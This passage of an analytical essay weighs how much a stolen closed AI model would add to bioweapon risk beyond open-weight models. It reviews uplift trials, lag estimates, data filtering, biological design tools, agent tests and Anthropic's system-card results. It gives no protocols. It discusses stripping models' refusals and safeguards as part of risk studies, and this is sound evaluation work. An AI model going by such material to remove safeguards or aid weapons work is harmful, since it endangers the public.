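One traditional explanation for such results is that practical skill is hard to learn from text. Even the participants in the Cambridge trial who had AI named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. A technique that depends on how something looks or feels is easier to learn from a video than from a paragraph. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes the evidence on laboratory uplift as mixed but still counts limited practical skill as a significant barrier for non-experts.

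But the task-by-task results don't fit that explanation well. The researchers had expected cell culture to be difficult because it depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy. More than half of the people without AI managed it anyway, and AI seemed to help most with this task. AI helped least with cloning, much of which is working out on paper which pieces of DNA and supplies to use. The models often got these wrong. People with AI submitted their first requests for supplies sooner than the others, but they were no quicker to submit correct ones.

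A novice may lose days to a wrong answer that an expert would notice at once. A better model can make fewer such mistakes, but it cannot improve a user's manual skill. If errors in the advice were the main obstacle in 2025, newer models should help more at the bench, and a stolen closed model that is more accurate than the open ones could give a real advantage. Improvements in either kind of model would matter less if the main obstacle was manual skill. The cloning results favour errors in the advice as the main obstacle, though they come from a single task that few people completed.

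A third cause may be that participants questioned the models poorly. About 40% of the AI group in the laboratory never uploaded a picture to a model, although a picture is often the easiest way to ask what has gone wrong with an experiment. Yet neither heavy use of AI nor uploading pictures predicted success at cell culture, so using the models more would probably not have helped by itself. Participants may have needed better training than the four hours they received. In the computer study, novices who deferred to the model tended to score higher, which suggests that some of the others rejected good advice. Deferring would have worked less well in cloning, where the advice was often wrong.

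Between the second and the last week, participants with AI came to think it was helping them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Like the second group, people who judge AI's usefulness from test scores do so without seeing how much it helps in practice.

Some of these obstacles may shrink. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* notes that a model can become more capable when software lets it plan, call other programs and act on their output. Hong and colleagues point to newer systems built for biology that make fewer errors in analysing sequences. Such software can be connected to an open-weight model as well as a stolen one, so it is likely to make both more capable.

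### Whether novices are the right people to test

Some critics of these trials say that trained people matter more than novices, partly because they start with a higher chance of success, so the same proportional increase adds more to it. Trained people also know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer. Hong and colleagues suggest that this may explain why researchers have reported successful collaborations with AI in biology while the novices in their own study gained so little. Consistent with this, the biologists in OpenAI's 2024 study gained more than the students, although chance could explain both gains. A model might be most useful to someone who has laboratory experience in a neighbouring field and lacks only the specialist knowledge.

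The counterargument is that a trained person has less to learn and could often find the rest in the literature. There are also far more novices than biologists, and novices are the people Dario Amodei worries about. Nobody knows how many more novices than trained people would make a serious attempt, or how much more likely each trained person would be to succeed. But if both ratios were a hundred to one, multiplying everyone's chance of success by the same factor would add equally many successes in each group.

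For a theft, I think it matters more that the two groups may differ in how much they gain from a *better* model. The novices in the computer study often failed to draw out abilities that the models showed when working alone. Someone who already fails to use much of an open-weight model's ability may gain little from a more capable stolen model. A trained person can use more of a model's knowledge, so he is more likely to benefit from a better one. But novices could instead gain more, because a more capable model might need less guidance and make up for their poor questions. No trial has compared how much the two groups gain from a better model.

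None of the laboratory trials described here included trained biologists. METR explains that trials with experts are harder to run because experts are harder to recruit than students, success at original research is harder to define than success with an established method, and potentially harmful research needs stricter oversight. The lack of such trials matters most for Anthropic's CB-2 threshold, which concerns expert teams and novel weapons, because trials of undergraduates attempting standard techniques provide almost no evidence about either.

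### What the internet-only baseline leaves out

Every study described so far compared people who had AI with people who had only the internet. To see what this leaves out, split the measured ratio into two parts:

P(success with closed AI) ÷ P(success with internet only) = [P(success with open-weight AI) ÷ P(success with internet only)] × [P(success with closed AI) ÷ P(success with open-weight AI)]

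The trials estimate the left-hand side. Marginal uplift is the last factor, and calculating it requires the middle one, which none of the trials measured. Suppose the true ratio on the left was 1.42 in 2025. If an open-weight model would have made novices 1.3 times as likely to succeed, the closed models added a factor of only 1.09. They added nothing if the open-weight model would have helped as much as they did, and the full 1.42 if it would not have helped at all.

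The trials therefore give a ceiling on marginal uplift for the people, tasks and models they covered, provided that an open-weight model is no worse than having no AI. That condition could fail if a weaker model misled novices so badly that they would have done better without it, as may have happened with cloning. For the laboratory tasks, the best estimate of the ceiling is 1.42, and values above 2.62 are unlikely. For the computer tasks, the ceiling is higher, at about 3.4 times as many correct answers.

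The ceiling applies only to models from mid-2025. Bengio and colleagues estimate that open-weight models lag the frontier by less than a year. If that also holds for biology, people can now download models about as good as the ones in the laboratory trial, which ended more than a year ago. The trial's result would then belong in the baseline, as help an attacker can already get for free, and a model stolen today would have to provide more help than that to add risk.

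The trials therefore give only limited support to either side of the argument. The small effect in lab work was measured with models that are no longer at the frontier, so it doesn't show that stolen frontier weights would be harmless. Nor does the large effect on the computer tasks show that a theft would be dangerous, because open-weight models may also give that help.

### A trial that would measure marginal uplift

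None of these studies assigned one group to an open-weight model and another to a closed one, and none used a model released in 2026. Active Site says it is committed to repeating its trial as models improve. A trial designed to measure what stolen weights would add would need at least two groups with AI, one using the best open-weight model and the other using an unreleased or newly released closed model. Both models would be unrestricted, and both groups would have the internet and the same public biological software. A third group with no AI would allow comparison with the earlier trials.

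Each AI group should have a single model. The participants in Cambridge could switch between three developers' models and compare their answers, which a thief with one set of weights could not do. Both models should also run through the same interface with the same tools, so that differences in how polished the companies' products are don't affect the results. The researchers would have to host the open-weight model themselves, which would spare participants the difficulty of hosting a model. Real attackers would face that difficulty with either model, and a separate test could measure it.

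Choosing the tasks is harder. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend a task that almost nobody can complete without AI, because any success with AI then stands out. But if almost nobody completes it with AI either, as happened in the Cambridge trial, the researchers learn very little. A task that about half to two-thirds of people complete is more useful for comparing two models. Romero-Severson and colleagues also suggest dividing the work into parts and letting everyone attempt each part, even after failing an earlier one. This would produce more data from the same people and show where the better model helps.

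Suppose 69% of people complete a task with the open-weight model, which was the completion rate for cell culture with AI in 2025. By the same standards as before, a trial would need about 140 people in each group to detect a rise to 83% with the closed model (a ratio of 1.2), and about 635 to detect a rise to 76% (a ratio of 1.1). If the trial instead measured how many people completed the whole core sequence, starting from 5.2%, it would need about 30,000 in each group to detect a ratio of 1.1. A feasible trial could therefore find a substantial advantage on single tasks, but it could not show that the advantage over a whole project was negligible.

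The Cambridge trial cost $1.9 million. METR says most of the costs are fixed and that adding another model is straightforward once the participants are there. For this purpose the saving is smaller than it sounds, because dividing the same people among more groups weakens each comparison. METR considers skilled staff a greater obstacle than money, since the trial took four people more than a year.

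Trials are also slow. Four frontier models came out while the Cambridge trial was running, and a trial comparing open and closed models might measure a gap that has closed by the time the results are out. METR proposes running trials about twice a year, separately from the release schedule, and tightening a model's safeguards afterwards if the results are bad. It says this works only where a decision can be reversed. A theft can't be reversed, so a developer that waits for the results before securing a model may be too late.

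A cheaper study using computer tasks could come first. Each participant would use an open-weight model for one problem and a closed model for the next, so differences between people would largely cancel out. This isn't possible in the laboratory because people cannot unlearn a technique between attempts. The study would not capture what is lost in hands-on laboratory work, but it could show within weeks whether novices and trained biologists notice any difference between the two models.

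The laboratory trial would then also help to check or improve the quick tests that developers can run on every model. METR and the Los Alamos group both want occasional large trials for this purpose. If a trial showed how much a given lead on those tests improved people's laboratory work, analysts could interpret later leads without repeating the experiment. Until someone runs such a trial, the comparison between open and closed models depends mainly on the models' own test scores, and the evidence from Cambridge is that these scores overstate what a novice can do with the models.

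## What open-weight models and public biological tools already supply

On general tests, the best open-weight models of 2026 perform about as well as closed models released roughly six months earlier. The few direct measurements of biological ability give no sign of a much longer lag there. A group can also use public biological design tools, and AI agents, including open-weight ones, can now perform basic operations with some of these tools.

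### OpenAI's test of its own open model

Before OpenAI released its two gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tried to find out how dangerous other people could make them. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker who was skilled in machine learning and had millions of dollars to spend on computing, but couldn't build such a model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they removed the larger model's refusals and trained it further on biology and web searching. Assembling some of the training material took more expertise than a novice would have, so the result is nearer to a worst case than to what a typical user would achieve.

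For comparison, OpenAI tested three open-weight models that were already available to download (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and a helpful-only version of its closed model o3. OpenAI ran the study to assess the risk of releasing a model, but the results also help to assess the risk from stolen weights, because they compare an unrestricted closed model with open ones. The table gives the results on OpenAI's own four tests.

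| Test | What the model has to do | Specially trained gpt-oss against other open models | Against helpful-only o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions on know-how that is hard to find in writing | About level with Kimi K2 | One point better |
| ProtocolQA | Find errors in laboratory protocols | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 | Worse |
| Gryphon Free Response | Write long answers about the stages of an attack | No clear difference from any of the three | Worse |
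| TroubleshootingBench | Diagnose what went wrong in an experiment | Clearly better | Worse |

SecureBio ran four more tests, on which the specially trained gpt-oss scored, on average, about the same as o3 and three to five points above DeepSeek R1 with web search. It beat the human experts' score of about 20% on the long written answers, but stayed below their 54% at finding errors in protocols, even after training aimed at that weakness.

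TroubleshootingBench is probably the most informative of OpenAI's tests. Specialists with doctorates wrote the questions from protocols they had used themselves and that were not online, so a model could not have memorised the answers. Even the ordinary gpt-oss beat the other open models on it. On most of the other tests, at least one existing open model matched or nearly matched the ordinary version working without web search. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little to the biological capabilities already available but would not significantly advance them, and this contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

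The study probably understates how much more a stolen closed model would offer than an open one. OpenAI gave gpt-oss extra training in biology but only removed the refusals from o3, and a thief with the same budget could train the stolen model too. The study left out ChatGPT Agent, a newer closed product that worried OpenAI more than o3 did. The company had begun to treat it as High in biology in July 2025. OpenAI didn't give the other open models extra training either, so the study also understates what a group could get from them.

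The study does support a narrower conclusion: a well-funded group that stole o3 when OpenAI released it in April 2025 would have lost much of its advantage by August. By then, the public could download a model that, with expert training, roughly matched o3 on SecureBio's biology tests.

### The open models of 2026

Newer open models have overtaken gpt-oss. One is GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. The U.S. government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested it the following month. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judges it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with overall abilities similar to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. GPT-5.2 came out five months after OpenAI began treating ChatGPT Agent as High. If biological ability roughly follows general ability, people can now download a model whose biological ability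 is above the level at which OpenAI began taking those precautions.

Some evidence concerns biology directly. In the RAND interview, Steph Guerra said that her team had tested a few open-weight models and found their capabilities "quite comparable" to those of frontier models. She gave no scores and did not name the models, so her remark is best read as an expert's summary. She also worked on a RAND test of AI agents, reported in more detail, that found no appreciable difference between open and closed models in choosing biological software.

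SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, tested GLM-5.2 on cyber and biological tasks and found it only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Both of those models came out in April 2026, two months before GLM-5.2. If GLM-5.2 was still a few months behind them at its release, the total lag for open models is those few months plus the two that had already passed. This is the most direct estimate for biology, but "a few months" is vague and combines biology with cyber.

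Official attention has gone mainly to cyber. CAISI did ask GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions, but it measured only whether the model answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were right. GLM-5.2 answered more of the questions than the American models did. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* tested 52 open and closed models on requests they should decline, and their refusal rates spanned more than 90 percentage points. These figures matter for ordinary users, but a determined group can cheaply remove refusals from open-weight models, so the figures are a poor guide to what such a group could obtain.

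Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, shows the same emphasis. In August 2026 the company announced that it would withhold the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safety and security controls. It did so because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai published cyber scores and released the weights after vetted security partners had examined the model. CAISI's published preliminary results for Moonshot's Kimi K3 include a test of writing software exploits. No official body appears to have published a measurement of either model's accuracy in biology.

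Developers of open models could fill this gap, but few do. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of their evaluation criteria, and most met none. They also argue that existing evaluation methods, largely designed for closed models, miss risks specific to weights that anyone can download. Zhang describes the model card, a document that developers usually publish with a model, as the main way of disclosing test results, so outsiders often have little other information.

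The open-weight model Beam is a recent exception. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes from tests by the developer and a third party that Beam's chemical knowledge is comparable to that of other open-weight models and no more than general, publicly available science. The comparison doesn't show how far ahead closed models are.

### How far behind the open models are

Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones differ partly because they cover different abilities. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which has tracked cyber skills since 2023, found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro perform about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. *The Open-Weight Problem*, a biosecurity commentary from The Counterfactual,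 gives a general lag averaging about three months and says it is shrinking. The table adds lags calculated from release dates.

| Source | Ability | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Counterfactual | General | Average of open models | About 3 months |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI | Cyber | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
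| SaferAI, in The Next Web | Cyber and biology | GLM-5.2 | "A few months" |
| Wallace and colleagues | Biology | Specially trained gpt-oss | About 4 months on SecureBio's tests, longer on most of OpenAI's |

All of these lags are measured from a closed model's release. If an intruder stole a finished model before its release, their lead over open models would also include the time until that release. If the release were three months away and open models took another six months to catch up, the intruder would have nine months before they could download an equally good model.

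A lag in months also doesn't show how much better the closed model is. If models improve faster, the closed model's advantage can grow even while the lag stays at six months. The size of that advantage depends on what people measure, as CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 and four other models illustrate.

| Test (score in %) | GLM-5.2 (open) | DeepSeek V4 Pro (open) | Claude Opus 4.8 (closed) | GPT-5.5 (closed) | Claude Mythos Preview (closed) |
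|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond: graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| FrontierScience: science olympiad problems | 74.5 | 73.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| PortBench: rewriting software in another language | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| ExploitBench: building software exploits | 21.4 | No score | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

On the science questions, which include biology, the open models score nearly as high as the closed ones, and chance could explain most of the differences. On the two software tests, the best closed model scores at least roughly twice as high as GLM-5.2. The science tests consist of short problems with known answers, and scores on GPQA Diamond are so close to the maximum that a better model could score only slightly higher. The software tests require a long piece of work. CAISI also keeps PortBench private, so developers cannot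 train their models on its tasks.

Import AI (2026) quotes AISI as finding a larger gap on another set of tests than on its "narrow cyber tasks". Jack Clark, who writes the newsletter, takes this as a sign that open models can look strong on familiar problems but generalise less well. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models, so he has an interest in that conclusion, but CAISI's scores also support it.

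### Whether the general lag holds for biology

The best evidence that a model's biological ability follows its general ability comes from a side experiment in the gpt-oss study. OpenAI had cut several collections of biological text in gpt-oss's training data by about half. It had not done this for its closed model o4-mini, which did about as well as gpt-oss on general tests. Wallace and colleagues therefore expected o4-mini to be better at biology, but when they removed its refusals and tested it, the two models performed about equally well. A single pair of models from one company can't establish a rule, but the result makes it less likely that models' biological ability lags far behind their other abilities.

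The cyber estimates are a weaker guide to the lag in biology. A computer can check whether an exploit works, so a developer can let a model practise on thousands of problems and reward every success. In much of biology, a plan can be tested only in a laboratory, which takes days or weeks. Catching up quickly is therefore easier in cyber, and the lag there may be shorter than in biology. Biology also depends more on what the model knows. Wallace and colleagues point out that many harmful capabilities come from combining knowledge rather than from reasoning, though a model with web search can look up much of what it lacks.

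A reasonable working estimate is that open-weight models lag the frontier by half a year on written biology questions. This fits CAISI's general estimate and is close to what SaferAI and OpenAI found. The lag could be longer for help with a long biological project, because open models are further behind on long software tasks, but nobody appears to have measured it. Novices might not notice the difference, but a trained team that set an agent to work for days probably would.

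By that figure, the open-weight GLM-5.2 roughly equals GPT-5.2, which came out about half a year after the models used in the Cambridge trial. The help that the trial's participants had is therefore already free to download, and the trial's result belongs in the baseline, provided that open-weight models are as good in practice as in tests.

### Taking biology out of the training data

The lag in biology would grow if developers of open models filtered dangerous knowledge out of the training text. Unlike refusal training, filtering leaves little for an attacker to uncover, because the model never learns the material.

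In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues used a multi-stage filter to remove text on dual-use biology, which has both peaceful and harmful uses, from training data. They then trained several models from scratch on the filtered text. Filtering greatly reduced the models' scores on questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. The models also withstood much more retraining than models with ordinary safeguards, which usually fail after a few dozen training steps. But they could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it, for example through a search tool.

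Nobody knows how well filtering would work on frontier models. The filtered models had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). GLM-5.3 Flash, the smaller version of GLM-5.3, has 320 billion, about 46 times as many. A larger model can learn more from the small amounts of material that a filter misses, and may work out some of what was removed from the biology left in its training data.

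Halving the biological text had no visible effect in the comparison between gpt-oss and o4-mini. This result is less discouraging than it seems, because OpenAI halved several broad collections, while O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove a narrow body of knowledge completely. A model trained on half as many papers on ordinary molecular biology may still learn nearly everything that the papers have in common. OpenAI also removed especially hazardous text from gpt-oss's training data, and Wallace and colleagues accept that an attacker who put it back might gain something.

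Another weakness of filtering is that one capable unfiltered model makes filtering the others nearly irrelevant, because an attacker can choose among all the open models. Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek would all have to filter, as would any company that later caught up with them. Filtering also makes a model less useful to medical researchers, because much of the text that might help an attacker helps them as well.

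Filtering can raise or lower the risk that a theft adds, depending on who filters. In the earlier invented example, the group had a 3% chance with an open-weight model and 3.3% with the stolen one. If every open developer filtered and the 3% fell to 2.5%, the ratio would rise from 1.1 to 1.32 and the difference from 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points. The risk without a theft would be lower, but a theft would add more to it. If the closed developer filtered as well, the 3.3% would also fall, because the stolen copy would have the same gaps in its knowledge as the original. Filtering a closed model is thus one of the few safeguards that would survive the theft of its weights. OpenAI already does some of this, since it reused for gpt-oss a filter it had made for the closed model GPT-4o.

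### What public biological tools can do

A group without stolen weights can also get biological design tools. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) cites an index of more than 1,100 AI-enabled biological tools released since 2019. Most of the best known are free to download, and very few have any safeguards. Many only display or annotate existing data, which does little to help someone make a weapon. Lee and colleagues are concerned about the tools that predict biological properties or generate new designs.

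Researchers have used models trained on genomes to design working viruses that infect bacteria. Others have shown that protein-design tools can produce variants of dangerous proteins that some DNA-screening software misses, which weakens a defence that would otherwise still work after a theft of AI weights. But Lee and colleagues also cite studies suggesting that the tools struggle to produce designs that escape screening and still function.

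In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), Guerra says most of the dangerous thresholds for AI in biology have not yet been crossed. She worries more about open tools and data, including those from universities, than about those drug companies keep private. A company's private data can make its tools much better than public ones, but stealing a language model would not give a thief access to either, so a group with the stolen weights would have the same biological tools and data as a group with an open-weight model.

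Biological design tools would add little to the chances of a group that wanted a known weapon, because it would have little to design. They are more relevant to Anthropic's CB-2 threshold, which concerns well-resourced teams making something new. Such a team is also more likely to have the laboratory it would need to test a design.

### AI agents that operate the tools

If the tools are the same for both groups, a stolen model can help only by choosing and using them better. Lee and colleagues tested this with seven models released between February and April 2026, each working as an agent that plans, runs programs and acts on the results. Four were closed (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3) and three were open (DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6).

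The first part tested whether the agents could name a suitable tool. It had 61 questions, each asked once with a list of 53 tools to choose from and once without the list. Thirty-two questions asked about a single function, such as generating protein structures. The other 29 described a biological goal that carried some risk and left the agent to work out what kind of tool it needed.

Six of the seven models scored above 80% on the simple questions with a list, and the open and closed models did about equally well. Scores on the riskier questions were mostly between 30% and 70%. Part of the drop came from closed models refusing to answer or from filters blocking them. But models that answered nearly everything also did worse, so the riskier questions were probably harder. The two sets covered different material, so it is difficult to say how much of the drop came from having to apply knowledge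 to a realistic goal.

The second part tested whether the agents could use two tools, one that predicts how mutations help a virus escape immunity and one that designs proteins. Each agent had ten attempts at every version of a task. To imitate users with different amounts of knowledge, the versions ranged from a bare request to one with detailed biological guidance. The tasks were demonstrations, and the researchers did not make any of the resulting proteins.

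Most agents that attempted the tasks could do them, though not every time. Lee and colleagues traced many of the failures to a single slip, such as mishandling a data file, in an otherwise sensible attempt. On the harmless version of the protein task, the open models were about as reliable as the closed ones. In earlier OpenAI results on an AlphaFold task, which Lee and colleagues cite for comparison, a specially trained GPT-4o succeeded 10% of the time and o1 never did. We can't calculate a rate of improvement from different tasks, but agents have clearly become much better at running such software.

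Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their study can't show that open and closed models are equally good at biological design. The tasks were too easy to separate the best models from the competent ones. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 also refused most of the tasks involving viruses or were blocked by filters, so their scores on those tasks reveal little about their ability. To measure what a theft would add, researchers would have to repeat the virus tasks with helpful-only versions of the closed models.

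### Whether skill with the tools is now scarce

Richard Moulange expected agents to run the specialised tools for people, and this has partly come true. The skill needed to choose a tool and get it running no longer seems scarce, because a free model can supply much of it. Lee and colleagues think many of the failures would disappear if a person, even one new to the tool, supervised the agent by checking its work and asking questions.

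A small difference in reliability on each step can grow over a long project. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project has ten steps and fails if the agent gets any of them wrong. An open-weight agent that gets each step right 90% of the time would finish 35% of such projects, and a stolen one that gets each step right 95% of the time would finish 60%. The five-point difference per step would make success 1.7 times as likely. A test of single steps could easily miss a difference that small, especially with ten attempts per task.

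If a supervisor caught half of the errors, the weaker agent would get each step right 95% of the time and the stronger one 97.5%. They would finish 60% and 78% of the projects, and the ratio would fall to 1.3. A careful supervisor would make up for part of what the weaker model lacks, so a stolen model would help most where nobody in the group could tell when the agent had gone wrong. But the supervisor would need to know what to look for. In the RAND tests, giving the agents more biological detail did not reliably improve their work, and made it worse on one task.

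The hardest part of design work is probably finding out which designs work. A tool may generate thousands of candidates, most of them useless. A project would have to filter them by computer, make the promising ones, test them in a laboratory, and often revise them and start again. An agent can help with the filtering and interpret the results, but it cannot replace the tests. Lee and colleagues expect the risk to rise as the tools become more accurate, because a group would then need fewer attempts. That improvement would come from the biological tools, so it would help a group with an open-weight model as well as one with stolen weights.

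A stolen model could still add to what free models offer if it were much better at judging designs before anyone made them, or at learning from failed experiments. Either ability would save a team laboratory time. The RAND tests were too simple to detect such an advantage, and CAISI's scores suggest that closed models lead open ones most on long, difficult work. Harder biological tests of the newest closed models, without their safeguards, could show whether the advantage exists.

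## What the newest closed models add

The best public evidence about what a thief would obtain is in system cards, the documents that developers publish alongside new models. A developer can test a model with its safeguards removed before anyone else has access to it, and the cards include some of the results. But the developer also chooses the tests, pays the graders, sets the pass marks and interprets the results. It could understate the danger, since a dangerous model brings costly obligations, or overstate it, since such a model also impresses customers and investors.

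Anthropic's cards are the most useful here because the company tests people as well as models. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists a trial for Anthropic and none for the six other developers it covers, which include OpenAI and Google DeepMind. OpenAI's 2024 study concerned GPT-4, a much older model. In the card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic says it withholds some thresholds and results because they are too sensitive, but shows its full assessment to outside testers.

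### Anthropic's trials with people

To test Opus 4, released in May 2025, Anthropic gave novices up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The novices were split into groups of 8 to 10. One group had only basic internet resources, and the others also had a Claude model without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Average scores were 25% for the internet-only group, 42% for the group with Claude Sonnet 4 (a smaller model released at the same time), and 63% for the group with Opus 4. Anthropic reports an uplift of 2.53 times for Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Sonnet 4. All the participants made critical errors.

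Anthropic's analysis had put the limit of acceptable risk at 2.8 times. The company decided that 2.53 was too close to that limit to rule out that the model had reached the predecessor of its CB-1 threshold, and released the model with stricter protections. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* (Ho and Berg, 2025) quotes Anthropic calling this step "precautionary and provisional".

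To test Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, Anthropic asked people with doctorate-level knowledge to write a step-by-step protocol for reconstructing a virus that is difficult to work with. Graders looked for 18 critical errors, any one of which would probably make the protocol fail. The group with Opus 4.5 scored 0.668 out of 1, which was 1.97 times the score of the group with only the internet, and averaged 5.8 critical errors. In earlier rounds, people using Opus 4 scored 0.498 with 8.4 errors, and people using the still older Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.403 with 9.6 errors.

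Anthropic repeated the exercise for Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced in April 2026. The participants were biologists with doctorate-level training but no background in weapons or defence. Six had the internet alone, ten also had Opus 4.6, and twelve had a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview. Each had 16 hours to work. Nobody produced a complete protocol, but the protocols written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for those written with Opus 4.6.

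Secondary accounts of this trial give scores of 0.64 with Mythos Preview and 0.37 with the internet alone, a ratio of about 1.7. The card shows the scores in a chart but doesn't state the averages. *Section 2*, an unofficial summary, gives the lowest control score in the chart as 0.27, which would make the ratio 2.4. Anthropic also included an earlier control group, so 0.37 and 0.27 may be scores for different groups, and the error counts are safer to use.

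Anthropic also had Mythos Preview write the protocol alone, as an agent, five times. Those attempts averaged 4.0 critical errors, slightly fewer than the biologists made with the same model. By this measure, the biologists added little to what the model could do alone, and someone with less training might have obtained a similar document. That person would be less able to find the remaining errors.

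Anthropic made its pass mark harder to reach between the two virology trials. Before the Opus 4.5 trial, it registered two results that it would treat as an important sign of growing capability: a score more than twice the control group's, or fewer than 4.5 critical errors on average. Opus 4.5 narrowly missed the first and fell somewhat short on the second. Mythos Preview would have met the second, but by then Anthropic required fewer than 1.8 errors and counted the trial as evidence about known weapons rather than about its higher threshold. Anthropic had warned that the original marks were very cautious and might change, and it pointed out that the protocol in question is already published. The change is defensible because a plan with four critical errors still fails, but it shows how much the conclusion depends on the developer's judgement.

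In a second trial of Mythos Preview, which was closer to novel work, ten biologists had up to 16 hours to design a catastrophic biological scenario with the model's help. The outside graders judged no plan to be both much improved by the model and likely to succeed, and they considered the results similar to those of earlier models. Specialists, by contrast, could consistently construct largely feasible scenarios.

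### Dividing by the older model

As in the earlier trials, the baseline here is the internet alone, so none of the headline ratios measures marginal uplift over open-weight models. An older closed model can stand in for the missing open-weight baseline. Opus 4 came out six months before Opus 4.5, which is also the working estimate for how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones on written biology. A group that stole Opus 4.5 on its release might therefore have had a free alternative roughly like Opus 4.

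Dividing the score with Opus 4.5 by the score with Opus 4 gives 0.668 ÷ 0.498, or 1.34. That ratio overstates the newer model's advantage, because its users had four days and the users of Opus 4 had two. The control groups, who had only the internet, can be used to correct for the extra time. Dividing each score by its reported uplift gives control scores of about 0.34 in four days and 0.27 in two.

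| Comparison | Ratio of scores |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 against the internet alone | 1.97 |
| Opus 4.5 against Opus 4, ignoring the extra time | 1.34 |
| The same, if Opus 4 would have added as many points in four days as in two | 1.19 |
| The same, if extra time multiplies every score equally | 1.08 |

Opus 4.5 nearly doubled the biologists' scores compared with the internet, but it raised them by only 8% to 34% compared with Opus 4, a model six months older. In points, Opus 4 had already provided about two-thirds of Opus 4.5's gain over the internet.

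The other trials show the same pattern. In the planning trial of May 2025, the group with Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the internet group but only 1.5 times as high as the group with Sonnet 4. Everyone worked under the same conditions, which strengthens the comparison, but Anthropic tested an early version of Sonnet 4 that was probably weaker than the final one. In the 2026 trial, biologists with Mythos Preview avoided an average of 13.7 of the 18 critical errors and those with Opus 4.6 avoided 11.4, a ratio of 1.2. Those two models came out about two months apart, so the ratio could be larger for models released half a year apart.

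The difference could also be chance, because the groups were so small. Anthropic says the Mythos Preview group did significantly better than the internet group, but claims only a better average than the Opus 4.6 group. The Opus 4.6 group also made more errors than the group with Opus 4.5, an older model. (Anthropic gives the Opus 4.5 average as 5.8 in one card and 5.6 in the next.) The Opus 4.5 group had four days to use their 16 hours and the others had three, which may explain part of this. Differences between the participants may explain the rest, and if they can make an older model look better than a newer one, they can also create or hide a 20% advantage.

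An older Claude model is a rough substitute for a current open-weight one, even if the average lag is right. An open-weight model may match the older Claude on general tests but know less virology, because its developer filtered the training data or paid less attention to biology. In that case, the true ratio is higher than the calculated one. It is lower if a group trains its open-weight model further on biology, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The older Claude also came with Anthropic's search and research tools, which a group using open weights would have to assemble itself. A thief would have to do the same for the stolen model, so this difference matters less than it would in a comparison with an ordinary Claude account.

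The ratio of scores may also differ greatly from the ratio of chances of success. Any critical error would probably ruin the protocol, so success depends on how often a protocol has none. If errors occurred independently and nobody caught them, biologists averaging 4.3 errors would write a flawless protocol about 0.7% of the time, and those averaging 6.6 about 0.03% of the time. The ratio of these chances would be 27, compared with 1.2 for the scores, but the difference would be less than one percentage point.

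Errors are unlikely to be independent, because someone who understands one step is more likely to understand the next. A real team could also check its work. In the trial, the best protocol written with Mythos Preview and the best written with Opus 4.6 each had two critical errors. The newer model improved the average result but not the best one, and the best may matter more when one good plan is enough. But with ten or twelve people in a group, the best result depends heavily on who happened to take part.

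### What the developers conclude about their thresholds

During 2026, Anthropic became less confident that its newest models fell short of CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons. In April it judged that Mythos Preview did not reach CB-2 because the model was weak at open-ended scientific reasoning, strategic judgement and sorting good hypotheses from bad. In the June card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached CB-1. It again judged that the model fell short of CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than before. It added that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

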